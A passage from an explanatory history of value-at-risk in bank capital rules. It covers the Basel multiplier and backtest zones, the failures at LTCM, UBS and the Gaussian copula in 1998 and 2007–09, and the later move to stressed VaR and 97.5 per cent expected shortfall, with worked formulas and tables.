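The Gaussian method did best at 95 per cent but produced seven times too many exceptions at 99.95 per cent. Historical simulation did reasonably well at 99 per cent, but it assigns zero probability to any loss larger than the largest in its window. Its estimates also depend heavily on whether the window includes a day such as the crash of October 1987.

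### From one day to ten

Banks calculated value-at-risk for one day, and the Committee let them multiply it by $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, to get a ten-day value. If daily changes are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their sum over $h$ days is $h\sigma^2$, so the standard deviation grows by $\sqrt{h}$. For value-at-risk to grow at the same rate, the ten-day distribution must also have the same shape as the one-day distribution, as it does when daily changes are Gaussian with a mean of zero.

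The Gaussian figure for the currency contract becomes about 387,000 dollars over ten days. If it had stayed at that level for 60 days, the capital requirement would be 1.16 million dollars after applying the multiplier of 3. With historical simulation, the requirement would be 1.36 million dollars.

The scaling is too low if bad days tend to follow bad days. If the correlation between one day's change and the next is 0.2, and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the ten-day standard deviation is 3.79 times the one-day figure instead of 3.16 times. The scaling is also too low when volatility is rising, because it treats the nine days after a calm day as equally calm. It also fails for options, whose value doesn't change in proportion to the price of the underlying asset. The Committee accepted the scaling for options only during a transition period.

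Heavy tails have the opposite effect. If independent losses follow a power law, an extreme ten-day loss usually comes from one very bad day, and there are ten chances for that day to occur. The ten-day loss at a given probability is therefore larger than the one-day loss by a factor of $10^{1/\alpha}$, or 2.15 for a tail exponent of 3. The maximum of a record grows by the same factor when the record becomes ten times longer. Danielsson and colleagues concluded that the square-root rule overstates risk, contrary to what regulators had feared. Their argument is strongest far out in the tail and may not fully apply at the 99 per cent level.

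### Where the 3 came from

The multiplier drew the most complaints. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), in which US regulators adopted the rule, records that many respondents wanted a minimum of 1, and that most of these saw no adequate explanation for anything higher. The Committee had argued that market prices have fat tails, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, that models ignore trading within the day and miss exceptional events, and that many models value complex instruments with simplified formulas. It published no calculation deriving the number 3 from these weaknesses, and Danielsson and colleagues report that people had seen the number as a somewhat arbitrary political compromise.

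In 1997 Gerhard Stahl offered a justification in *Risk* magazine. It uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution with a finite variance can place far from its mean. For a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$,

$$P(|X| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

If the distribution is symmetric, at most half of this probability lies on the side of losses:

$$P(X \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{2k^2}.$$

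Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives $k = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$, so no symmetric distribution can have a 99 per cent value-at-risk above 7.07 standard deviations. This limit is about three times the 2.33 standard deviations that a Gaussian model gives.

The result depends on the assumptions about the distribution. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, summarise Stahl's argument without the assumption of symmetry, which raises the bound to 10 standard deviations and the multiplier to 4.3. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, assume instead that the distribution has a single peak, and get 6.59 standard deviations and a multiplier of 2.83. They found no violation of their bound in more than ten million comparisons with share returns. But they took the standard deviation and the 1 per cent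 quantile from the same stretch of data, so the comparisons do not test whether the bound would have held for the following month.

A multiplier of 3 provides a wide margin if the standard deviation is right. Under the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a one-day loss exceeds three times the Gaussian value-at-risk about once in 1,600 days. But Chebyshev's inequality protects only against errors in the assumed shape of the distribution, not in its standard deviation. If volatility doubles after the bank has estimated it, the 99 per cent loss under the worst symmetric distribution is 14 times the old standard deviation, and the multiplier covers only 7 times. The multiplier is also guaranteed to be sufficient only at the 99 per cent level, since the same argument at 99.9 per cent would require a multiplier of 7.2.

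Danielsson and colleagues thought the multiplier of 3 was unnecessarily high, because analysts know more about market returns than that their variance is finite. They also saw a perverse incentive, since a bank with an excellent model still had to multiply by 3 and a bank with a poor one by at most 4. Unless the supervisor forbids its model, a bank that reports half its true value-at-risk holds capital of only twice the true figure even with the maximum penalty, while an honest competitor holds three times the true figure. Danielsson and colleagues proposed a lower minimum multiplier and a wider range of penalties. US regulators kept the 3 and promised to monitor its effects.

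### The backtest

The penalties depended on a backtest, a comparison of a model's past forecasts with what then happened. Under the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counted its exceptions over the previous 250 trading days every quarter. It compared one-day forecasts with one-day results, because traders changed their positions too much over ten days for a fair comparison. The backtest therefore did not test the ten-day figure that determined the bank's capital.

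If exceptions are independent and each day has the same probability $q$ of producing one, the number of exceptions follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k} q^k (1-q)^{250-k}.$$

An accurate model has $q = 0.01$ and averages 2.5 exceptions a year. The table shows the Committee's three zones, the multiplier for each number of exceptions, and the probability of that number, in per cent, for models that actually cover 99, 98, 97 or 95 per cent of days.

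| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2 | 43.9 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 6.7 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 2.7 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 14.9 | 3.4 |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.4 |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 0.03 | 3.0 | 22.1 | 80.5 |

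The yellow zone begins at the smallest number of exceptions for which an accurate model has at least a 95 per cent chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone begins where that chance reaches at least 99.99 per cent. The multiplier rises in the yellow zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound, and the increase is meant to be automatic in the red zone.

The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model back to 99 per cent coverage. For example, five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98 per cent coverage. Under a Gaussian distribution, the 99 per cent quantile is 1.14 times the 98 per cent quantile, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4. The Committee noted that fat tails might require larger increases.

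A year of data does not reliably separate accurate models from inaccurate ones. If a supervisor rejects models with seven or more exceptions, an accurate model fails 1.4 per cent of the time, but a model that covers 97 per cent of days passes 37.5 per cent of the time. That model produces three times as many exceptions as it should, and with Gaussian losses its value-at-risk is about a fifth too low. Rejecting models with five or more exceptions reduces its chance of passing to 12.8 per cent but raises an accurate model's chance of failing to 10.8 per cent. The Committee introduced the yellow zone because no single cut-off kept both errors small. Lopez warned in *Regulatory evaluation of value-at-risk models* that more elaborate tests also often have low power and may misclassify models.

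More data would help. A test over 1,000 days that rejected models with 18 or more exceptions would reject an accurate model about 1.4 per cent of the time and pass the 97 per cent model less than 1 per cent of the time. But the bank's model, its portfolio and the markets would all have to stay much the same for the four years this takes. A stricter level would make it harder to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. At 99.9 per cent, an accurate model has no exceptions in 78 per cent of years, and a model with three times the proper rate of exceptions has none in 47 per cent.

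Like value-at-risk itself, the count does not measure how far losses exceed the limit. Some US respondents asked regulators to take severity into account, and the Committee told supervisors they could consider it, but severity does not affect the zones.

The probabilities in the table assume that daily results are independent. The Committee recognised that a sudden change in market conditions could by itself cause many exceptions, and allowed supervisors to be lenient in extraordinary cases. Ten exceptions, even if counted accurately, could therefore result from either a flawed model or a single month of unusual market conditions.

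### Six large US banks

The banks kept their daily forecasts confidential, so outsiders could not judge the models until Berkowitz and O'Brien obtained the records of six large US banks for *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002). For most of the banks, the data run from January 1998 to March 2000.

The six banks' models were cautious by the standard of the backtest, with 16 exceptions in 3,640 bank-days where accurate models would have had about 36. At four of the banks, average value-at-risk ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss actually exceeded on one day in a hundred.

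But 14 of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. In those three months the banks had exceptions on 3.6 per cent of days. In the rest of the period they had only two exceptions, whereas accurate models would have produced more than 30.

Some of the losses were also very large. At one bank, value-at-risk averaged 1.4 standard deviations of its daily results during those months, and its worst loss was 14.2. That bank had only three exceptions in the whole period, few enough that it would have stayed in the Committee's green zone. Only one of the six banks had enough exceptions to reach the yellow zone, and its losses beyond value-at-risk were among the smallest.

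Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models, which tracked tens of thousands of positions, with a simple GARCH model, which used only each bank's daily profits and losses and let volatility depend on recent results. The simple model gave lower value-at-risk on average and had exceptions on about 1 per cent of days, yet its total losses beyond value-at-risk were comparable to those of the banks' models, because it reacted faster. For four of the five banks with exceptions, its forecasts for August to October 1998 were 80 to 250 per cent higher than for the previous three months, while the banks' own forecasts changed by between minus 20 and plus 30 per cent. Some of the simple model's exceptions still clustered.

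The rule contributed to both faults. The requirement to use at least a year of data kept banks from adjusting quickly to new volatility, and the backtest penalised banks for too many exceptions but not for too few, which gave them a reason to overstate risk in normal times. Some banks also added up the figures for separate parts of their portfolios, which ignores offsetting gains, and all of them left fee income out of the forecasts but counted it in the results. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to nearly 1 per cent, but the clustering in 1998 got worse.

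Five of the six banks had exceptions in the same three months, although the correlations between pairs of banks' daily results were mostly below 0.2. Over five-day periods the correlations roughly doubled. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that the daily correlations were low because a crisis reaches different markets on different days and because banks have some freedom over when to report a loss.

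## How value-at-risk failed in 1998 and in 2007 to 2009

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a large US hedge fund, nearly collapsed in the autumn of 1998. It estimated its risk from past price changes, much as the banks did, but it had far more borrowed money at stake. Nine years later, the same kind of estimate failed at many of the world's largest banks.

### Long-Term Capital Management

LTCM invested money for institutions and wealthy clients. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 1997. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of capital and more than $25 of assets for each dollar of capital. It typically bought securities that were slightly cheap because few people traded them, bet against similar but more widely traded ones, and waited for the two prices to converge.

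Long-Term Capital Management estimated the standard deviation of its daily results at about 45 million dollars. If daily results are independent, the standard deviation for a month of 21 trading days is $45 \times \sqrt{21} \approx 206$ million dollars. On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. On 21 August the fund lost about 550 million dollars, or about 12 daily standard deviations. Over August it lost about 1.7 billion dollars, or about 8 monthly standard deviations. Under a Gaussian distribution, a monthly loss that large would be expected about once in $10^{15}$ years. By late September the fund had lost about 90 per cent of its capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 banks to put in 3.6 billion dollars to avoid a disorderly collapse.

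The estimate relied on the fund's many bets being nearly unrelated, as they had been in the data. But most of them were the same bet in different markets: that investors would not suddenly pay much more for safety and ease of sale. After the Russian default, investors paid much more for both everywhere, and the price gaps widened together. Suppose a fund holds 20 equal positions, each with a daily standard deviation of 10 million dollars. If they are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the total is 45 million. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.7, it is 169 million. If each position also becomes twice as volatile, it is 338 million, and the fund can expect to lose at least 550 million on about one day in 20.

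Liquidity, the ability to sell without moving the price, failed at the same time. A standard deviation calculated from market prices measures a holder's risk only if the holder can sell at those prices. LTCM's positions were too large for that, and other traders held the same ones. Taleb counts at least sixty finance PhDs who failed in that period with similar trades and identical methods of managing risk. When they all had to sell, each sale lowered the value of what the others still held.

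### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds had lost 27 per cent of its value since the start of the year. Its finance chief, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the firm was "seeing things that were 25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One commentator took this to mean events that happen once in 100,000 years.

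Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated the real figure. For large $k$, the probability that a Gaussian loss exceeds $k$ standard deviations is approximately

$$P(X > k\sigma) \approx \frac{e^{-k^2/2}}{k\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

If daily returns follow a normal distribution, a loss of five standard deviations should occur on one trading day in about 14,000 years. Calculating the probability of much larger losses required a custom function, because the original software returned zero for losses of nine or more standard deviations. A 25-standard-deviation loss has a daily probability of about $3 \times 10^{-138}$, or one day in $1.3 \times 10^{135}$ years. The commentator's figure was too small by a factor of about $10^{130}$.

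Fat tails make extreme losses much more likely if they follow a power law. Under the Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes on one day in about 74,000, or once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues were therefore wrong to say that fat tails make no practical difference because moving the decimal point by a hundred places still leaves an impossible event. But fat tails do not explain such losses "several days in a row". If days are independent, two in succession should come once in about 22 million years even under the Student t.

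Taleb uses Bayes' rule to work out what a trader should conclude from such an event. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that losses are Gaussian, $T$ the hypothesis that they follow a power law, and $E$ the event. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid T)}.$$

At least two partners of Long-Term Capital Management described its 1998 losses as a ten-standard-deviation event. The probability of such an event is one in $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ under a Gaussian distribution, but one in 203 under a Student t distribution with a tail exponent of 2 and the same scale. Someone who was 99.9999 per cent sure of the Gaussian before the losses, with this Student t as the only alternative, should afterwards give the Gaussian a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. A 25-standard-deviation event is only about $4 \times 10^{-135}$ times as likely under the Gaussian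 as under the same Student t, so no reasonable prior confidence in the Gaussian would survive it.

The calculation compares only two hypotheses. A Gaussian whose standard deviation had quadrupled since the last estimate would also explain the LTCM loss about as well as Taleb's power law does. The loss therefore refutes the model the firm was using, but it doesn't show whether the distribution had the wrong shape or an outdated standard deviation. Daily records from the banks help to distinguish these explanations.

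### Five US banks before and after June 2007

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, obtained the confidential daily value-at-risk and trading results of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. They split the data at June 2007, when the market for new mortgage securities began to collapse. For comparison they calculated two further versions of value-at-risk from each bank's own past results. One ranks the results of the previous two years. The other comes from a GARCH model, as in Berkowitz and O'Brien's study, with a daily update of the variance:

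$$\sigma_t^2 = b_0 + b_1\sigma_{t-1}^2 + b_2\varepsilon_{t-1}^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is the previous day's surprise. With values of 0.02, 0.88 and 0.10 for the three coefficients, and a standard deviation that starts at 1, a single surprise of five standard deviations raises the next day's standard deviation by 84 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of days with an exception, which should be 1.

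| Bank | Bank's model, before | GARCH, before | Bank's model, crisis | Ranked results, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.0 | – | 2.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

Before June 2007, the banks' value-at-risk figures were about two to three and a half times as high as they needed to be, partly because the forecasts still left out fee income, as in the 1990s. After that, the figures were too low. At bank 2, losses exceeded 12 times the average value-at-risk on one crisis day in a hundred, and the worst day's loss was nearly 40 times the average value-at-risk. The 1996 capital formula, which multiplies value-at-risk by 3 and scales it to ten days, gives about 9.5 times the one-day figure.

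The models failed mainly because they adjusted slowly. The banks based them on one to five years of market data, three on average, and typically added new data about a month late. During the crisis, 80 to 98 per cent of the variation in the size of daily profits and losses took place over periods shorter than a quarter, compared with 10 to 22 per cent of the variation in the banks' value-at-risk.

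A simple example shows how long the delay lasts. Suppose a bank estimates its 99 per cent value-at-risk by ranking losses from the last 750 days, losses are Gaussian, and volatility suddenly doubles. The estimate is still 2.33 old standard deviations when it should be 4.65, so the bank has exceptions on 12 per cent of days. After six months, only a sixth of the window is new. The estimate has risen to about 3.2, and exceptions still occur on 5.6 per cent of days, which is in the range that the five banks experienced, even though the bank in this example has the shape of the distribution exactly right.

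The GARCH model adjusted faster, and its exceptions clustered at only one of the five banks. It still had two to three times too many exceptions, and after one very bad day it forecast more volatility than followed. Giving it heavier tails brought exception rates at the three less damaged banks slightly closer to 1 per cent, but made the results worse at banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses. A version with Student t tails had exceptions on 7.1 per cent of days at bank 2, because it treated each huge loss as a rare draw from a heavy tail and not as a sign that volatility had risen.

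O'Brien and Szerszen also used extreme value theory to estimate expected shortfall, which is the average loss on days when losses exceed value-at-risk. Their estimates for the crisis were 17 to 45 per cent too low.

### UBS and the securities without risk

The five banks are anonymous, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission published an account of how the risk at UBS, a large Swiss bank, went unnoticed. According to that account, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote down about 42.8 billion dollars in 2007 and the first half of 2008, and did not know the extent or nature of its exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) until the beginning of August 2007.

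Half of the loss, 21.7 billion dollars, came from a product that UBS made itself. A bank can pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first defaults, and the highest loses money only after defaults have wiped out every tranche below it. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of such tranches. Its top tranche, called super senior, was rated AAA, the highest credit rating, and paid so little interest that few investors wanted it. UBS kept these super senior tranches and held about 50 billion dollars' worth by the time the crisis began. The low yield made the trade worthwhile only at great size, and UBS could fund it cheaply because its own credit was good.

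The risk reports hardly showed the position, because staff considered it "VaR neutral". UBS explained in an April 2008 report to shareholders that the AAA rating determined which past prices the model applied to a security, and prices for this kind of AAA product had barely moved over the five years of data used. For example, if daily price changes had a standard deviation of 0.01 per cent, a holding of 50 billion dollars would have a one-day Gaussian value-at-risk at 99 per cent of less than 12 million dollars.

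Other practices at UBS hid the remaining risk. Senior managers saw only net positions, and the reports left out any position that staff regarded as hedged, even if the hedge covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of their holdings. UBS based its stress tests on shocks from historical statistics and had discarded harsher shocks as unrealistic. Its traders expected they could sell 50 billion dollars of super senior tranches at short notice. In late May 2007 the managers of the business drafted a paper in which they forecast strong growth and a need for much higher value-at-risk limits.

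UBS's own research analysts were publishing evidence that subprime loans were deteriorating, but even they did not expect AAA securities to lose value. Staff trusted the bank's risk measurements, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no sign that anyone had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it.

### The Gaussian copula

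The top tranche is safe if mortgages default independently, because a large pool then has a nearly constant default rate. The tranche's value depends on how likely many borrowers are to default together. Many banks estimated this with the Gaussian copula, a formula that David Li published in 2000. A copula combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Li's version converts each loan's default probability into a point on a bell curve and assumes that the curves are linked by ordinary Gaussian correlation.

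In the simplest form, every loan $i$ has a hidden score

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i,$$

where $M$ is a common factor such as the state of the housing market, $Z_i$ is the borrower's own luck, and both are independent standard Gaussian variables. The correlation between any two scores is $\rho$. The loan defaults if its score falls below $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function and $p$ the loan's default probability. For a very large pool, the probability that more than a fraction $K$ of the loans default is

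$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\Phi^{-1}(K)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

The table applies the formula to a tranche that loses money only if more than 20 per cent of the loans default.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Loss probability if $p$ is 5% | Loss probability if $p$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.011% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.37% | 6.3% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | 14.6% |

If an analyst uses a correlation of 0.05 when the true one is 0.30, the estimated probability that a senior tranche loses money is too low by a factor of nearly 400. If the true default rate is also double the assumed rate, the probability rises from about one in 9,000 to one in seven. A junior tranche is less sensitive to the correlation because it is likely to lose money in any case.

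*WARNING* (Lo and Mueller, 2010) quotes Felix Salmon, who wrote in *Wired* that banks derived the correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against default. These swaps had existed for less than a decade, during which house prices soared and few borrowers defaulted together, so the correlation looked low. The formula also treated the correlation as a constant, although Salmon reports that specialists had warned banks about this.

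A correct correlation would not have removed the problem, because the Gaussian copula makes extreme events nearly independent. It therefore did worst for the securities that banks considered safest. If two securities have a correlation of 0.3 and each has a 1 per cent chance of default, the default of one raises the other's chance to about 5.6 per cent. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance, as a top-rated security might, the figure is only 0.4 per cent, and it tends to zero as defaults become rarer. With a Student t copula of three degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it tends to about 22 per cent.

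### Separating the causes

The assumption of thin tails, which gets most of the blame in popular accounts, did real harm in the copula but explains less of the banks' daily exceptions. Three of the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used plain historical simulation, which does not assume a normal distribution, and the GARCH model with Gaussian shocks did better than most of the banks' own models.

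The use of data from a calm period mattered more. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009) attributes it to "disaster myopia", the tendency to underestimate the probability of bad outcomes, especially rare ones from the distant past. Psychologists have found that people judge an event less likely the longer ago it last happened, and that they treat its probability as zero once it falls below some level. Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, argued that the models had the same bias because they needed large amounts of frequently recorded data, which came mostly from recent, unusually quiet years.

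Haldane compared what he called the Golden Decade, from October 1998 to June 2007, with records that in some cases go back to the 17th century. Over the long run, the standard deviation of British economic growth was 4 times as large as in the Golden Decade, and that of inflation was 7 times as large. British regulators asked banks to simulate the worst year in 25. In 2007, a bank using the previous 25 years of data would have simulated a 1.4 per cent fall in output, while the average fall for such a year in the long record was 3.8 per cent. Judged by share prices in the Golden Decade, October 1987, the month of Black Monday, was a 6.5-standard-deviation event, though many traders working in 2007 had lived through it.

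Longer records do not always help. Lo and Mueller point out that the United States had no significant nationwide fall in house prices between 1933 and the crisis, so 70 years of data would have given much the same answer as ten. In their view, analysts needed to understand what makes defaults occur together, and they cite a study of this by Khandani, Lo and Merton. When prices rise, interest rates are low and refinancing is easy, owners across the country borrow more against their homes at the same time. When prices fall, they cannot sell part of a house to reduce the debt. The boom therefore causes later defaults to occur together, but few defaults are recorded while it lasts.

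Correlated losses are a separate problem, because a bank can estimate the risk of each position well and still get the total wrong. Haldane notes that correlations between assets jumped when the crisis came. He also used share prices to estimate the risk of British banks at the 90 per cent level. The median estimate was about 40 per cent higher when other banks were in trouble at the same time.

Better statistics could not have captured risks that the model left out. Even if UBS had replaced the Gaussian with any other distribution, a position that the reports excluded as hedged would still have added nothing to the measured risk. The bank also ignored the chance that the insurers guaranteeing some of its securities would fail for the same reason as the securities.

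### When everyone uses the same limit

A limit on value-at-risk changes what banks buy and sell, and so changes the prices that the model is meant to predict. Danielsson argued in 2002 that risk forecasts become unreliable once people use them to control risk, because data from before the control reflect different behaviour.

O'Brien and Szerszen summarise a version of the argument by Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand. Suppose a bank has a value-at-risk limit of 10 million dollars and just meets it by holding 430 million dollars of shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent. If volatility doubles, the bank must sell half its shares. If many banks face the same limit, they all sell, prices fall, measured volatility rises again, and the limit forces further sales. When volatility falls, the process runs in reverse because every bank can hold more shares.

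The evidence for forced sales by banks is weaker than the theory suggests. The five banks' value-at-risk figures did rise together during the crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. But O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this to the same slow adjustment over months, and doubt that such slow-moving figures could set off a rapid spiral. Their data do not cover hedge funds, whose lenders can demand money within a day.

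Many of the hedge funds at the centre of the events of August 2007 bought shares that had recently fallen and sold shares that had recently risen, which steadies prices. Lo and Mueller suggest that the growing amount of money in such strategies may have caused part of the decline in US share volatility from 2003 to 2006. If so, people were measuring the risk of these trades with data from a market that the trades had helped to calm, and the calm ended when the traders withdrew.

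A value-at-risk limit can also do harm without forcing sales, because it steers traders towards risks the model underestimates. If two securities pay the same but one has a lower measured risk, a trader can hold more of that one under the limit, whether its risk is truly lower or the data fail to reflect it. Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on value-at-risk, made this criticism of LTCM in 2000: the fund used the same statistics to choose its positions and to measure their risk, so it accumulated positions whose risk the statistics missed. UBS's super senior tranches fit the same pattern, since they used up almost none of the bank's limits and required little capital, so the bank could accumulate them without anyone intending to take on hidden risk.

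### The case for the defence

In a published exchange with Taleb in 1997, Jorion argued that value-at-risk was meant to indicate the range of likely gains and losses, not the worst that could happen. Many practitioners defended it in the same way after the crisis. Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics, which grew out of JPMorgan's work on value-at-risk, told Nocera (2009), in *Risk Mismanagement*, that people had become overzealous and borrowed too much, and that this was a failure of management more than of risk management. Another risk manager compared the measure to an aircraft's altimeter, which pilots use although it has some error. Taleb replied that an altimeter's errors are Gaussian, so a pilot can allow for them, while nobody knows how large the errors are in markets.

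Some of the evidence supports the defenders. At four of the five US banks, the exception rate over the whole period did not differ significantly from 1 per cent. Many of UBS's faults, such as reporting only net positions and setting no ceilings on size, were decisions by managers. Haldane recalls a meeting before the crisis at which British officials asked banks why their stress tests were so mild. One banker answered that staff had no incentive to run severe ones, because in such a shock they would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

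The number of exceptions was correct on average, but that average combined years with almost none and a crisis with three to ten times the expected number. Even a measure for ordinary days should get the one-in-a-hundred loss right, and from June 2007 value-at-risk did not. Careless managers were also not the only ones who used it beyond ordinary days. The 1996 rule based the capital that was supposed to keep a bank from failing on extraordinary days on value-at-risk, with a multiplier to cover the difference.

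Goldman Sachs is the best example of value-at-risk working as its defenders intended. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost small amounts on ten days in a row. Viniar told Nocera that the firm compared its results with its risk models every day, and that the run of losses led it to call a meeting of about 15 people. They spent three hours reviewing every position and discussing their sense of the market, then decided to sell or hedge the mortgage securities, which spared the firm the losses that its rivals took in the summer of 2007. The models had helped managers notice that something had changed, but they gave no reliable estimate of how bad a rare day could be, and eight months after the meeting Viniar was explaining the 25-standard-deviation moves.

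## What replaced value-at-risk, and how it has done since

Banks entered the crisis of 2007 with risk estimates based on calm years, so the Basel Committee's first repair was to make them use data from a bad one. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) added a second figure, stressed value-at-risk. A bank takes its current portfolio and calculates the 99 per cent value-at-risk over ten days as before, but with price changes from a continuous 12-month period of significant financial stress. The capital requirement became the sum of two terms:

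$$C_t = \max\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\, m_c\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}\} + \max\{\mathrm{sVaR}_{t-1},\, m_s\overline{\mathrm{sVaR}}\}.$$

Here sVaR is the stressed figure, the bars denote 60-day averages, and both multipliers are at least 3.

Suppose prices are three times as volatile in the stress year as in a calm one. In a calm year, the 1996 rule required capital of 3 times the ordinary value-at-risk. The new rule adds 3 times the stress-year value-at-risk, which brings the total to 3 + 9 = 12 times the ordinary figure. If a similar crisis returns, the old requirement triples to 9 times the calm-year value-at-risk, just when banks can least afford it, while the new one rises by half, to 18 times. According to DerivSource, the Committee's impact study estimated that the whole package would raise trading capital by an average of two to three times its existing level.

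Stressed value-at-risk corrects for an unusually calm sample, but it assumes that the next crisis will be no more volatile than the one in the data. It also requires prices from the stress year, which don't exist for products invented since then.

### Expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent

The second repair replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average of the losses that exceed value-at-risk. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed the change, concluding that value-at-risk fails to capture tail risk and had encouraged banks to take on that risk. Banks would calculate expected shortfall at the 97.5 per cent level, as a single figure from a stress period instead of two figures added together. The Committee adopted the change in January 2016 and revised the standard in 2019.

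The level of 97.5 per cent keeps the new figure close to the old one when losses are Gaussian. For a Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, expected shortfall is the density at the quantile divided by the probability beyond it:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{0.975} = \frac{\varphi(1.96)}{0.025} = \frac{0.0584}{0.025} = 2.34.$$

For a normal distribution, the 99 per cent value-at-risk is 2.33 standard deviations. *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2014) compares the switch from value-at-risk to expected shortfall to changing a road sign from 50 to 80 when a country moves from miles to kilometres.

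For a Student t distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, density $g$ and 97.5 per cent quantile $q$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ES}_{0.975} = \frac{g(q)}{0.025}\cdot\frac{\nu+q^2}{\nu-1}.$$

With three degrees of freedom, $q$ is 3.18 and $g(q)$ is 0.0192, so expected shortfall is 5.04. When the distribution is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, expected shortfall is 2.91 and the 99 per cent value-at-risk is 2.62.

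| Distribution, standard deviation 1 | 99% value-at-risk | 97.5% expected shortfall | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Student t (10) | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2% |
| Student t (5) | 2.61 | 2.73 | 5% |
| Student t (3) | 2.62 | 2.91 | 11% |

The new measure therefore gives a noticeably higher figure only when the tail is heavy, and even then the increase is modest. For a pure power law with tail exponent $\alpha$, expected shortfall is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the 97.5 per cent quantile, and the 99 per cent quantile is $2.5^{1/\alpha}$ times it, so

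$$\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{0.975}}{\mathrm{VaR}_{0.99}} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,2.5^{-1/\alpha}.$$

If losses follow a power law, the ratio of 97.5% expected shortfall to 99% value-at-risk is 1.11 for a tail exponent of 3, 1.26 for 2 and 4.8 for 1.1. Market returns mostly have exponents above 2, so the two measures give a bank similar figures. Tripling the volatility triples both figures, so the choice of data matters more to a bank than the choice of measure.

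The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the current standard that covers the calculation, therefore sets detailed rules for the stress period. A bank must search back to at least 2007 for the 12 months in which its present portfolio would have lost most. Because many of today's risk factors (the prices and rates that determine a portfolio's value) have no record that long, the bank may run the search on a reduced set and scale up the result. If expected shortfall in the past year is $10 million on the reduced set and $12 million on the full set, the bank multiplies the reduced set's stress-year figure by 12/10, so $40 million becomes $48 million. This assumes the missing factors would have raised expected shortfall by the same proportion in the stress year as in the past year.

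### Longer horizons and smaller offsets

The 1996 rule assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any trading position within ten days, but in the crisis banks had to hold positions for much longer while the positions lost value. The new standard assigns each risk factor a horizon of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days. Large companies' share prices get 10 days, credit spreads on risky corporate bonds get 60, and the least liquid credit factors get 120.

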